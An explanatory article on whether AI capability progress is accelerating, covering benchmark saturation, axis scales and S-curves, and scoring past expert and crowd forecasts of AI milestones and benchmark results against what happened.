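# Is AI Progress Accelerating? Capability Trends, the Forecasting Record and How to Read Them

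## What would count as an acceleration?

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) mainly by giving different systems the same benchmark over time and comparing their scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred mathematics problems scored by the percentage a system gets right. The frontier is the best score any system has reached by a given date. Whether AI progress is accelerating depends on how the frontier moves, but much of the argument is about how badly people predicted where it would be.

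Most of the systems at issue are language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and then produce text or computer code. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers first train a model on billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Each mistake leads to small adjustments in the strength of the model's internal connections. Training compute is the amount of calculation used in training, and for most of the past decade better models came largely from using more of it.

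Developers then refine the model. One method, reinforcement learning, scores the model's attempts and reinforces the successful ones. It works particularly well for mathematics and code because a program can check the answer. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned to work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024, an important date in arguments about acceleration.

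Benchmarks can lose their usefulness as models improve. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the test's apparent maximum. A benchmark isn't necessarily saturated when models outscore people, because their scores may still differ clearly from each other. Nor is it saturated when the best models cluster at a low score, since a new kind of model may well do better. Of the 60 language benchmarks examined, 29 showed high or very high saturation.

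Long trends in AI progress are hard to see because the tests keep changing. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, from the newsletter Second Thoughts, explains that when a test becomes too easy, someone replaces it with a harder one. Scores on the two tests aren't comparable, so there is no single trend line to extend.

### Level, rate and scale

The level of AI capability is how good the best systems are now. The rate is how much the level rises in a year, and acceleration is a rise in the rate. Progress can be fast without accelerating, like a train running at a steady 300 km/h.

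People don't agree on a unit for AI progress as they do for trains, and whether progress is accelerating can depend on the unit chosen. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year grows to 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and then 64. The amount added each year keeps growing, and the sixth year adds more than the first five combined. On an ordinary (linear) axis, where each centimetre stands for the same amount, the curve is nearly flat at first and then rises steeply. On a logarithmic axis, where each centimetre stands for the same multiplication, it is a straight line, because the rate stays at one doubling a year.

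An ordinary axis also makes an exponential curve seem to have taken off just recently, whenever the chart ends. If the same series continues to year ten, when it reaches 1,024, the 64 that looked like a sudden jump in year six now looks like part of the flat stretch.

Two of the best-known measures of AI progress differ in this way. The time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes at a given success rate, has grown from seconds to hours by repeated doubling. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks, has risen in a much straighter line. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), whose method underlies the ECI, found that the time horizon rises roughly exponentially with its capability score. The two measures therefore show much the same progress, even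 though a chart of the time horizon looks more alarming. The frontier in the paper's data gained about 0.55 points a year, which its conversion formula translates into a time horizon that multiplies by about 7.6 each year.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) offers a workable convention. It takes the logarithm of the time horizon, leaves the ECI untransformed, and treats a straight line on either measure as a constant rate of progress. Acceleration is an upward departure from that line. Under this convention, a time horizon that curves upwards on a linear axis is not evidence of acceleration unless its doubling time is also getting shorter.

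The logarithmic scale is only a convention, however. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that talking about rates requires a scale with equal steps, like degrees Celsius, and that nobody has one for AI capability. Its best example is that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If minutes measured capability directly, that one version change would be a bigger advance than everything from the dawn of computing up to Opus 4.5. Hardly anyone believes this, which is a decent reason to prefer the logarithm, but it doesn't prove that each doubling is an equal step in ability.

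The objection seems right, but a claim about acceleration can still be checked if it specifies a unit, as in "the doubling time fell from eight months to four." "AI is getting smarter faster" doesn't specify one, so nobody can check it as stated.

### Three ways for timelines to shrink

Timelines are the dates by which people expect AI to reach some milestone. People who say that timelines have shrunk from decades to months may mean that events arrived before their forecast dates. They may mean that AI systems now solve benchmarks sooner after the benchmarks are released. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) treats benchmark turnover as an indirect sign that capabilities are accelerating. Or they may mean that doubling times have become shorter. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the time horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, with a possible acceleration in 2024. Only a shorter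 doubling time is an acceleration in the strict sense.

The different meanings of acceleration are easy to confuse. CFG's *Beyond the AI Hype*, a think-tank report, lists "accelerating technical progress" and "dramatically shortened expert timelines" together as reasons to expect transformative effects within years rather than decades. But expert timelines can shorten dramatically while technical progress continues at the same pace.

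Suppose a quantity doubles every 12 months, and some milestone lies at 64 times today's level. Reaching it takes six doublings, or six years. A forecaster who assumes a doubling time of 24 months expects it to take twelve years. The milestone then arrives six years earlier than the forecaster expected, even though the growth rate stayed constant.

The error grows with the number of doublings needed to reach the milestone. With the same two doubling times, a twofold milestone comes one year early and a thousandfold milestone (ten doublings) comes ten years early. So a string of ever larger surprises doesn't show acceleration either, because a single mistake about a constant rate can produce it.

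The problem gets worse if the forecaster keeps publishing updates. After three years the quantity stands at 8 times its starting level, with three doublings to go. Still assuming 24 months per doubling, the forecaster now predicts a wait of six years, down from twelve in the first forecast. If the forecaster then notices the true doubling time, the predicted wait immediately drops to three years. Anyone following only the forecasts would have seen the wait fall from twelve years to three in just three years, and would naturally conclude that something had sped up.

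Expectations can also swing back. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes scepticism about short timelines during 2025, then a sudden burst of predictions in early 2026 that an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) was imminent. In its account, AI had simply been "getting a bit more useful every month for years now". Progress may not have been quite that even, but expectations moved in both directions while AI kept improving, so they are a poor measure of how fast it improves.

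An event that arrives earlier than forecast can still be evidence of acceleration, depending on the rate the forecaster assumed. If the forecast extended the measured past trend and the event came early anyway, the trend itself may have changed.

Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) describes one such case. Its author works at METR, the organisation that measures time horizons. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the 2019–2025 trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. The author forecast 24 hours, to allow for a possibly faster recent pace. By February, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, was already about 12 hours. On a logarithmic scale, that is more than half the distance from five hours to the year-end forecast.

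This forecaster knew the past rate of progress, so the miss is some evidence of acceleration. It is weak evidence on its own, because the 95% confidence interval around the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and at the low end there was hardly any progress to explain.

### A steady climb through an S-shaped test

Benchmark scores bring a distortion of their own. They stop at 0% and at 100%, and as Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, point out, a bounded score cannot reveal whether growth is exponential. What it does instead is trace an S. The usual formula for this, in its simplest form, is

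score = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Ability and difficulty are both measured in logits here. One extra logit of ability multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.7. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of the test scores 50%.

Now let ability rise by exactly one logit a year, from three below the difficulty of the test to three above it.

| Year | Ability minus difficulty | Score | Gain over the year |
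|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 5% | – |
| 1 | −2 | 12% | 7 points |
| 2 | −1 | 27% | 15 points |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 23 points |
| 4 | +1 | 73% | 23 points |
| 5 | +2 | 88% | 15 points |
| 6 | +3 | 95% | 7 points |

Someone writing in year three would report that the yearly gains had tripled. Someone writing in year six would report that AI had hit a wall. Ability rose at the same rate throughout. (The equal steps are equal by the lights of the formula, of course, and the y-axis essay notes that other S-shaped formulas can fit benchmark data just as well. Any of them would produce the same illusion.)

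The same thing happens with real scores. Epoch AI publishes many models' results on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for a hard school mathematics competition, and on FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics test that goes up to research level. OpenAI released three of these models about six months apart. On OTIS Mock AIME, GPT-4o (the August 2024 version) scored 6%, o3-mini scored 77% in January 2025, and GPT-5 scored 91% that August, so the gain fell from 71 points to 14. On FrontierMath, the same models scored 0%, 11% and 27%, so the gain rose from 11 points to 16. Progress in 2025 therefore seems to have slowed sharply on the easier test and sped up on the harder one. On the ECI, the two gains were about 11 and 9 points.

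By the same arithmetic, benchmarks can saturate sooner after release because they are designed differently, even if the rate of progress hasn't changed. In the table, the climb from 5% to 95% takes six years. If the designers publish the test when the best model already scores 27%, it takes four. If they instead pick tasks of more similar difficulty, so that each logit of ability moves the score as much as two did before, the whole climb takes three.

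Ge and colleagues suggest a second kind of S-curve, unrelated to scoring, in which technologies themselves tend to start slowly, improve fast and then level off. They treat a model's time horizon as the product of two such curves, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning. They also prove that the product of several staggered S-curves can look much like exponential growth until the last one flattens. A straight line on a logarithmic axis may therefore come from a succession of techniques rather than one steady process. In such a model, the growth rate can rise when a new technique takes hold and fall again once it matures, so the acceleration would be real but temporary.

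## When did AI researchers expect milestones, and when did they come?

The longest record of what AI researchers expected comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has asked them nearly the same questions four times since 2016. Many of the questions are about milestones, such as writing a school essay or winning at poker. AI has now reached enough of these milestones to compare the forecasts with what happened.

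The first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), went to 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 answered. The second, reported in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), went to about 4,271 people who had published at the same two conferences and got 738 responses. The third, run in autumn 2023 and reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), covered six publication venues, offered $50 for taking part and got 2,778 responses. AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. Its main figures appear in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio.

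The two right-hand columns give the year by which the respondents, taken together, saw a 50% chance.

| Survey | Responses | Machines better at every task | All occupations automatable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 (21%) | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 (17%) | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2,052 (10%) | 2042 | 2098 |

The "every task" column is the one that makes headlines. AI Impacts calls this level high-level machine intelligence and defines it as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that science carries on without major disruption, and to think about what would be feasible rather than what people would adopt. The date came forward 13 years between 2022 and 2023, after moving by a single year in the previous six. (AI Impacts first reported the 2022 date as 2059, and a later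 clean-up of the data made it 2060.)

The survey respondents are people who publish papers, not necessarily those who build the largest models. In 2023, industry researchers were only 61% as likely as average to respond. The 2024 survey probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, according to Portfolio, because those companies now publish less at the venues where the survey found its names. AI Impacts' *FAQ* makes a decent case that the sample is otherwise sound, since the invitation doesn't reveal the survey's slant and nearly everyone who starts the survey finishes it. It also concedes that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable.

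### From three answers to one date

Nobody in the 2023 survey had to say "2047". Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and the researchers fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) through them. The curve F(t) is that person's probability that the milestone will be feasible within t years. The researchers then averaged the curves of all n respondents:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

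The published date is the year when this average reaches 50%. If three people give probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10% for 2047, the average is 50% and the date is 2047.

The result can therefore differ from the middle respondent's answer, and people who think a milestone will never come can move it a long way. The 2023 team entered "never" as 100 million years. If a fifth of the sample answers that way, their curves stay at zero for any date of interest, so everyone else must average a 62.5% probability before the whole group reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both fitting and combining the curves require judgement calls.

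### Two ways to ask, two different decades

The researchers asked every timing question in two forms. Half of the sample named the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. The two forms are logically equivalent, so someone who would answer "40 years" for a 50% chance in the first form should answer "50%" for 40 years in the second.

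In practice, the two questions get very different answers. In 2016, respondents asked for a year gave a median of 40 years for machines to outdo humans at every task, while those asked for the chance within 40 years gave a median of 30%. In 2023, asking for a year put even odds at 2040, 17 years away, and asking for a probability put them at 2057, 34 years away. The two groups were randomly chosen halves of the same profession, answering in the same month. The published date of 2047 is a compromise between the two results, and Grace and colleagues don't know which form of the question gives more accurate answers.

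Asking about occupations instead of tasks changes the forecasts even more, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. In 2016, the forecast date for all occupations was 77 years later than the date for all tasks. The gap was 104 years in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024.

The gap between the answers about tasks and occupations may come partly from how the questions were set up. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume undisrupted science. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a real surgeon may make full automation feel further off. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation"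 but not when they read "task", or ignored the instruction about adoption. Grace and colleagues offer all of these as possibilities but say they can't explain the gap.

Any claim that AI researchers expect human-level AI by a certain year therefore depends on which question they were asked, and that choice shifts the date by several decades. Comparisons between surveys are safer, because AI Impacts kept the wording almost unchanged.

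### What came early and what came late

The milestones are more concrete. In the 2016 survey, a few dozen randomly chosen respondents considered each of 32 milestones, and the 2023 survey added others. A milestone counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it in less than a year if it chose to. Something can be feasible well before anyone does it in public, which makes the forecasts hard to grade. The arrival dates below are therefore upper limits, and the milestones may have become feasible a little earlier.

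Most of the outcomes come from Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 review in Asterisk magazine that graded the whole 2016 list. "Not by 2023" means the milestone had not been reached when the review was written. The forecasts are the combined medians in the survey papers, from 2016 unless marked otherwise.

| Milestone | Even odds by | Reached | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best humans at new Angry Birds levels | 2019 | Not by 2023 | At least 4 years late |
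| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019 | 1 year early |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Not by 2023 | At least 1 year late |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players half the time | 2022 | Not by 2023 (disputed) | At least 1 year late |
| Write clean Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | 2021 | 3 years early |
| Outperform professional testers on all Atari games | 2025 | 2020 (disputed) | 5 years early |
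| Write a high-grade school history essay | 2026 | 2023 | 3 years early |
| Beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played | 2034 | Not by 2023 | Not yet due |
| Physically wire a new house (2023 survey) | 2040 | Open | Not yet due |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 2025 | 25 years early |
| Solve a long-standing unsolved mathematical problem (2023 survey) | 2050 | 2026 | 24 years early |

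DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol before the 2016 survey opened, but that victory doesn't count towards the survey's Go milestone. Grace and her colleagues asked about a much harder task, winning with only as much practice as a human gets, which tests how efficiently a system learns. AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while Lee had played perhaps 50,000 in his life.

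The largest forecasting errors by far were in mathematics. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek announced that a model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a notoriously hard contest for North American undergraduates where the best human score that year was 90. Participants in forecasting tournaments also expected AI to succeed at the mathematical olympiad for school students later than it did.

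The 2023 respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve unsolved problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. AI systems settled several long-standing open problems within three years. Whether particular proofs meet the milestone is debatable, because its wording requires the system to work without further human input, but that doesn't explain an error of more than twenty years.

AI could also write code earlier than researchers expected, though the 2016 survey's example, quicksort (a standard method for sorting a list), is simple by today's standards. The 2023 survey included a harder task, building a whole website that can take payments, and respondents gave AI even odds of doing it by 2028. The coding agents of 2026 can very probably do it already.

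Physical tasks have taken longer than researchers expected, including folding laundry, which they thought would be one of the easy ones. That milestone requires a robot to fold as fast as a shop employee, so a promotional video of a robot folding one shirt doesn't count unless the robot matches that speed. The 2023 respondents estimated that AI was 17 years from being able to wire a house from a one-sentence instruction.

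Several verdicts are disputable, even in games. *atari early*, a post from AI Impacts, treated the Atari milestone as met ahead of schedule, while Alexander still listed it as open three years later. Patrick Levermore, who scored the same 32 forecasts independently, changed two verdicts within days of publishing, on StarCraft and on whether AI could explain its moves in a game. One of Alexander's tables lists transcribing accented speech in a noisy room as achieved in 2022, but the next lists it as not yet achieved. Such disagreements can easily change the verdict on a forecast that was off by two years, but not on one that was off by 25.

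### Were the 2016 respondents about right?

Alexander judged the 2016 survey's forecasts "just right". By his count, the experts' predicted dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six others, and only one result, Angry Birds, fell outside their 90% range.

*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (Levermore, 2023) reached a similar conclusion by adding up probabilities. If forecasters give ten events a 30% chance each, about three should happen. On this basis, the 2016 respondents expected about nine of the 32 milestones by early 2023, and Levermore judged that ten had happened.

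Levermore also computed a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. In Levermore's corrected version, the experts scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.26 if they had expected every milestone to take one and a half times as long, and 0.29 if they had shortened their timelines by the same factor. So the overall pace they expected was about right, although their score was not much better than answering 50% every time.

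Levermore used only the answers of people whom the researchers had asked for a year, which tend to be earlier because of the framing effect. Alexander's dates seem to be the same kind of answer. For a song good enough for the US Top 40, for example, Alexander gives 2026, which matches the ten years that Levermore reports for that half of the sample. The paper's combined median is 11.4 years. For the school essay, the milestone that Alexander found most impressive, the review gives 2023 ("exactly right") and the paper gives 2026.

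By the paper's dates and Alexander's verdicts, however, at least eight of the eleven milestones counted as met came a year or more early. Four were overdue: Angry Birds, laundry, StarCraft, and beating novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes' play. On these numbers, the 2016 respondents expected progress to be somewhat slower than it was.

That count exaggerates how often the respondents' forecasts were too late, though. By 2023, a milestone forecast for 2026 could have arrived early but couldn't yet be late, so any grading done partway through will find too many early arrivals. Levermore's method avoids this problem because it compares the number of milestones that had happened with the number expected by the same date. Overall, the respondents predicted about the right number of milestones for early 2023 but were wrong about which ones would have happened. Language and coding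 advanced faster than they expected, while games and robotics advanced more slowly.

Results in mathematics have since strengthened the case that the panel's forecasts were too late overall. It expected a top Putnam score around 2050, and its dates for the hardest intellectual milestones on its list were far too late, even if it got some things right about poker.

Alexander found that nine milestones came earlier than the 2022 respondents expected and none came later. Eight of the nine fell outside the respondents' 90% range. Some had already happened when the survey went out. An AI called Pluribus had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but the respondents expected that milestone in 2027. They expected the Python milestone in 2025, four years after Alexander thinks AI reached it.

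The respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something already done, and so taken the question to mean something harder. Alexander has a good answer to this, which is that they also overestimated the time needed for milestones that were still open. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed and, in the view of the review's judges, met five of these, which the respondents had expected to take five, four, five, ten and nine years. The respondents again expected Angry Birds to come first, and there was almost no correlation (0.1 to 0.2) between the tasks they expected soonest and the tasks AI managed first.

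In 2023, Planned Obsolescence described this as part of a wider pattern in which nearly everyone underestimated language models, even after some large surprises earlier in 2022. The criticism fits the 2022 survey much better than the 2016 one.

### Did AI change, or did opinion?

In a single year, researchers moved their median date for machines that outdo humans at everything from 2060 to 2047. That 13-year shift would measure how much AI sped up only if the medians tracked AI progress.

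Researchers did change their minds between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The 2023 survey drew on more venues, but where Grace and colleagues checked, respondents from the original two conferences gave very similar answers to everyone else. The question's framing can't explain the change either. In 2023, the half of respondents who gave probabilities had the slower forecast, 34 years, but this was still shorter than the 37 years from both halves combined in 2022. Among respondents asked for a year, the average (with extreme answers trimmed) moved about 12 years earlier, with a confidence interval from roughly 8 to 17.

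However, the medians are an odd gauge of AI progress. Between 2016 and 2022, AI went from AlphaGo to language models that could write passable prose, but the median date moved by only one year. The year by which respondents saw a 10% chance moved later, from 2025 to 2029, and the date for automating all occupations moved 26 years later. Anyone who measured progress by these surveys would conclude that AI had stalled or regressed for six years and then advanced sharply in one.

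In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues resurveyed some of the people who had answered a 2016 survey, and reported the results in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Their combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence had moved from 2062 to 2076, though the group was small and the change wasn't statistically significant. Several of the forecasts for nearer milestones had moved earlier.

The forecasts for a novel that makes the New York Times bestseller list show how loosely dates can follow events. The 2016 paper had 2049. Zhang and colleagues got 2034 in their 2019 survey. In 2022 the date was around 2038, and in 2023 around 2030, according to The Decoder. So it moved about four years further away during the period when language models went from curiosities to competent writers. (The 2019 survey changed the wording of many questions, which may account for some of this.)

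In 2023, forecasts for individual tasks moved much less than the headline forecast. Across the 32 repeated milestones, the expected date came forward by one year on average, compared with 13 years for the headline, with 21 milestones moving earlier and 11 later. The gap is smaller in proportional terms, because the tasks were expected much sooner to begin with. Seven of the 32 changes were statistically significant, all towards earlier dates, where chance alone would produce one or two. Several of the seven involved language, including answering open-ended questions and writing a bestselling novel, as one would expect from people who had just spent a year with ChatGPT. The forecast for routinely proving publishable theorems did not change.

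Some shifts were informative. In Alexander's figures, the forecast for the Putnam milestone moved from 2051 in the 2016 survey to 2027 in the 2022 survey, which was only about two years too late. Researchers had seen something in AI mathematics that justified bringing the date forward by decades, but their answer about AI in general didn't reflect it.

Alexander suggests that many respondents aren't calculating dates. Charles Platt observed that forecasts of transformative AI always seem to put it about 30 years away. A respondent who thinks a task is "hard but not hopeless" may say six years in 2016 and six years again in 2022. If AI achieves the task in 2023, the first answer is off by one year and the second by five, though the same thinking produced both. Across the milestones, the median forecast date moved three years later in the six years between the surveys. It would not have moved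 if respondents had kept to their original dates, and would have moved six years if they had kept giving the same number of years. A shift halfway between the two would explain why the profession forecast so well in 2016 and so badly in 2022.

The 2023 drop looks less dramatic next to an older survey. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, who gave even odds that by around 2040 to 2050 machines would be able to do most human professions as well as a typical person. That definition was easier to meet than the one used in 2023, but the 2023 forecast was back in the same range a decade later.

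The 13-year drop is therefore good evidence that ChatGPT and its successors changed researchers' minds, but weak evidence about whether AI progress sped up. It is equally consistent with a sudden acceleration and with steady progress that most of the field had been ignoring until ChatGPT made that difficult.

Grace and her colleagues asked about acceleration more directly by having respondents compare the first and second halves of their own time in the field. In 2016, six years before ChatGPT, 67% said progress had been faster in the second half and only 10% said the first. Most respondents in 2023 also chose the second half. The median respondent in each survey had spent only five or six years in the field, so respondents were typically comparing two short periods.

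## How accurate were forecasts that could be scored?

Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to judge than forecasts of milestones such as writing a good history essay, because people can argue for years about whether an AI has met such a milestone. Since 2021, several groups have asked people to forecast benchmark scores. Most asked for a probability distribution as well as a best guess, so readers can check whether the forecasters had considered the actual score plausible.

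### MATH and MMLU, 2021 to 2023

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who teaches machine learning at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The third tested whether systems recognise actions in short videos. The fourth tested robustness, meaning how well a system identifies small pictures after someone has altered them slightly to fool it.

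The forecasters predicted that the best MATH score would rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 2022, and according to Planned Obsolescence they thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The result was 50.3%. On MMLU they predicted 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. Both results were outside their 90% ranges. They weren't uniformly sceptical about AI, since they were close on video (73.0% predicted, 75.3% achieved) and too optimistic about robustness, where they predicted 70.4% and the best system scored 66.6%.

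The MATH record came from Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, which Google published on the day of the deadline. Had the deadline been a day earlier, the forecasters would have missed by much less. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good track record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026. They gave only about a one-in-four chance that AI would pass Minerva's 2022 score by then.

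Steinhardt then made a personal forecast for June 2023, publishing the reasoning in advance in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022). MATH scores had been rising by about 2.9 points a month. At that pace, they would reach 85% a year later. But on other benchmarks, gains had usually slowed after a big early jump, so Steinhardt assumed 60% of the previous pace, which gave 71%.

A separate estimate, based on improvements that engineers could plausibly make, such as a better way of choosing among a model's many attempts at a problem, also came to 71%. Steinhardt then allowed for a 12% chance that nobody would make much progress, and for a slightly higher forecast on the prediction site Metaculus, and settled on a median of 73%. The forecast gave a 10% chance of a score below 55% and a 10% chance of one above 90%.

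The MATH result was 69.6%. On MMLU, Steinhardt's median was 82% and the result was 86.4%. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, put the results at the 41st and 66th percentiles of the MATH and MMLU forecast distributions, both near the middle. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters missed MMLU badly for the second year running. In July 2022 their median had been 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining the strengths of two existing models would give 74.2%.

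Steinhardt also found that the forecasts had mostly been right for the right reasons. The biggest omission was that new models would be trained on more data as well as being larger. However, both 2023 records came from GPT-4 (the MATH one from a version with extra mathematical training), so the two successes were not independent. If OpenAI had released GPT-4 six months later, both forecasts would probably have been too high.

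The same Metaculus crowd did less well further ahead. In July 2022 it expected the MATH record to reach 88% by June 2025. Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) records a best score of 94.8% by the end of 2024, so the crowd was too low even with six extra months. (That page also shows a crowd median of 95%, which looks uncannily accurate, but the question stayed open until the day it resolved.)

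### Superforecasters and experts in the same tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, people who had forecast accurately in earlier tournaments, and the rest were mainly experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear weapons. They worked in teams, and the organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

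By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to four AI results. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long texts. The table's last row is gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

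| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score achieved on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI on every question, the superforecasters by more. It's hard to judge how much this counts against them, because the four results aren't independent. Better language models raise all four at once. If the results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would multiply to about 3 in 100,000, and the experts' to about 1 in 500. If they were as closely linked as possible, the chance of getting all four would equal the chance of the least likely one, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The true chance for each group lies between these extremes. Even a 2.3% chance would make the results very surprising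 given the superforecasters' forecasts, but at 8.6%, the experts' record could happen to a decent forecaster.

The experts forecast AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters, but the two groups scored almost the same over all 38 questions. The experts had also expected faster progress in climate technology, and there their forecasts were less accurate. They predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts' better scores on AI may therefore partly reflect a tendency to expect rapid change in every technology.

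There were probably few AI experts as well. Hadshar counts nine who answered the tournament's question about the arrival of advanced AI, compared with more than 30 superforecasters.

The institute notes that progress on benchmarks was faster than participants expected, then says it wants to track how "this acceleration" continues. The forecasts support the statement about expectations, but they don't show that progress accelerated.

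### Did forecasters underestimate everything about AI?

A longer-running set of forecasts covered more than benchmarks. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress on Metaculus, and 69 had resolved by June 2023. Open Philanthropy (2023) published an analysis of where each result fell within the crowd's probability distribution. If the crowd was unbiased, about a tenth of the results should fall in each tenth of the distribution.

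Taken together, the 69 results showed no bias either way. The crowd underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. It also slightly overestimated economic measures such as the market value of technology companies, though chance could explain that.

The analysis itself gives good reasons to doubt that AI is improving quickly on tests while the rest of the world fails to keep up, a popular view that this result fits. Some of the computing questions were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI. The number of papers posted in a given six months may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions resolved before ChatGPT came out or very soon after.

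The finding about benchmarks is more reliable, because benchmark scores at least measure what AI systems can do. Even so, the Metaculus crowd only narrowly beat a forecaster who treated every value in the allowed range as equally likely on these questions, and it scored far below its own average on other subjects. Its good forecasts for MATH and MMLU in 2023 were therefore not typical of its record on AI.

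### The 2025 survey

By late 2024, forecasters had several years of surprises to learn from. AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, asked its readers to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 took part. Half of them expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030, much earlier than the researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, who gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2047.

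Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results. RE-Bench contains open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and a strong human solution gets 1. SWE-bench Verified uses real software bugs and requests, Cybench uses tasks from professional hacking competitions, and OSWorld tests everyday computer tasks. The last column shows the share of forecasters' 80% ranges that contained the result. Ideally, this would be about 80%.

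| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

These forecasts were much more accurate than those from 2022. The forecasters correctly expected huge gains in a single year. Their forecasts were 20 points too low on Cybench and about 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, and their ranges were about the right width.

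However, the near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that raised the record from 2% to about 24% in the company's own tests. The median forecast was around 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and around 10% above it afterwards. These errors offset each other, so the overall median was almost exactly right. The later forecasters also had a misleading starting point, because o3 never scored above about 19% in tests by Epoch AI, whose results were used to score the forecasts.

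The same announcement moved the SWE-bench Verified record from 55% to 72%. Because one model changed the starting point on two of the five benchmarks, the table contains fewer than five independent tests of forecasting skill. Two of the results are also slightly less reliable. The RE-Bench figure comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and stronger models may have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, after the forecasts were made.

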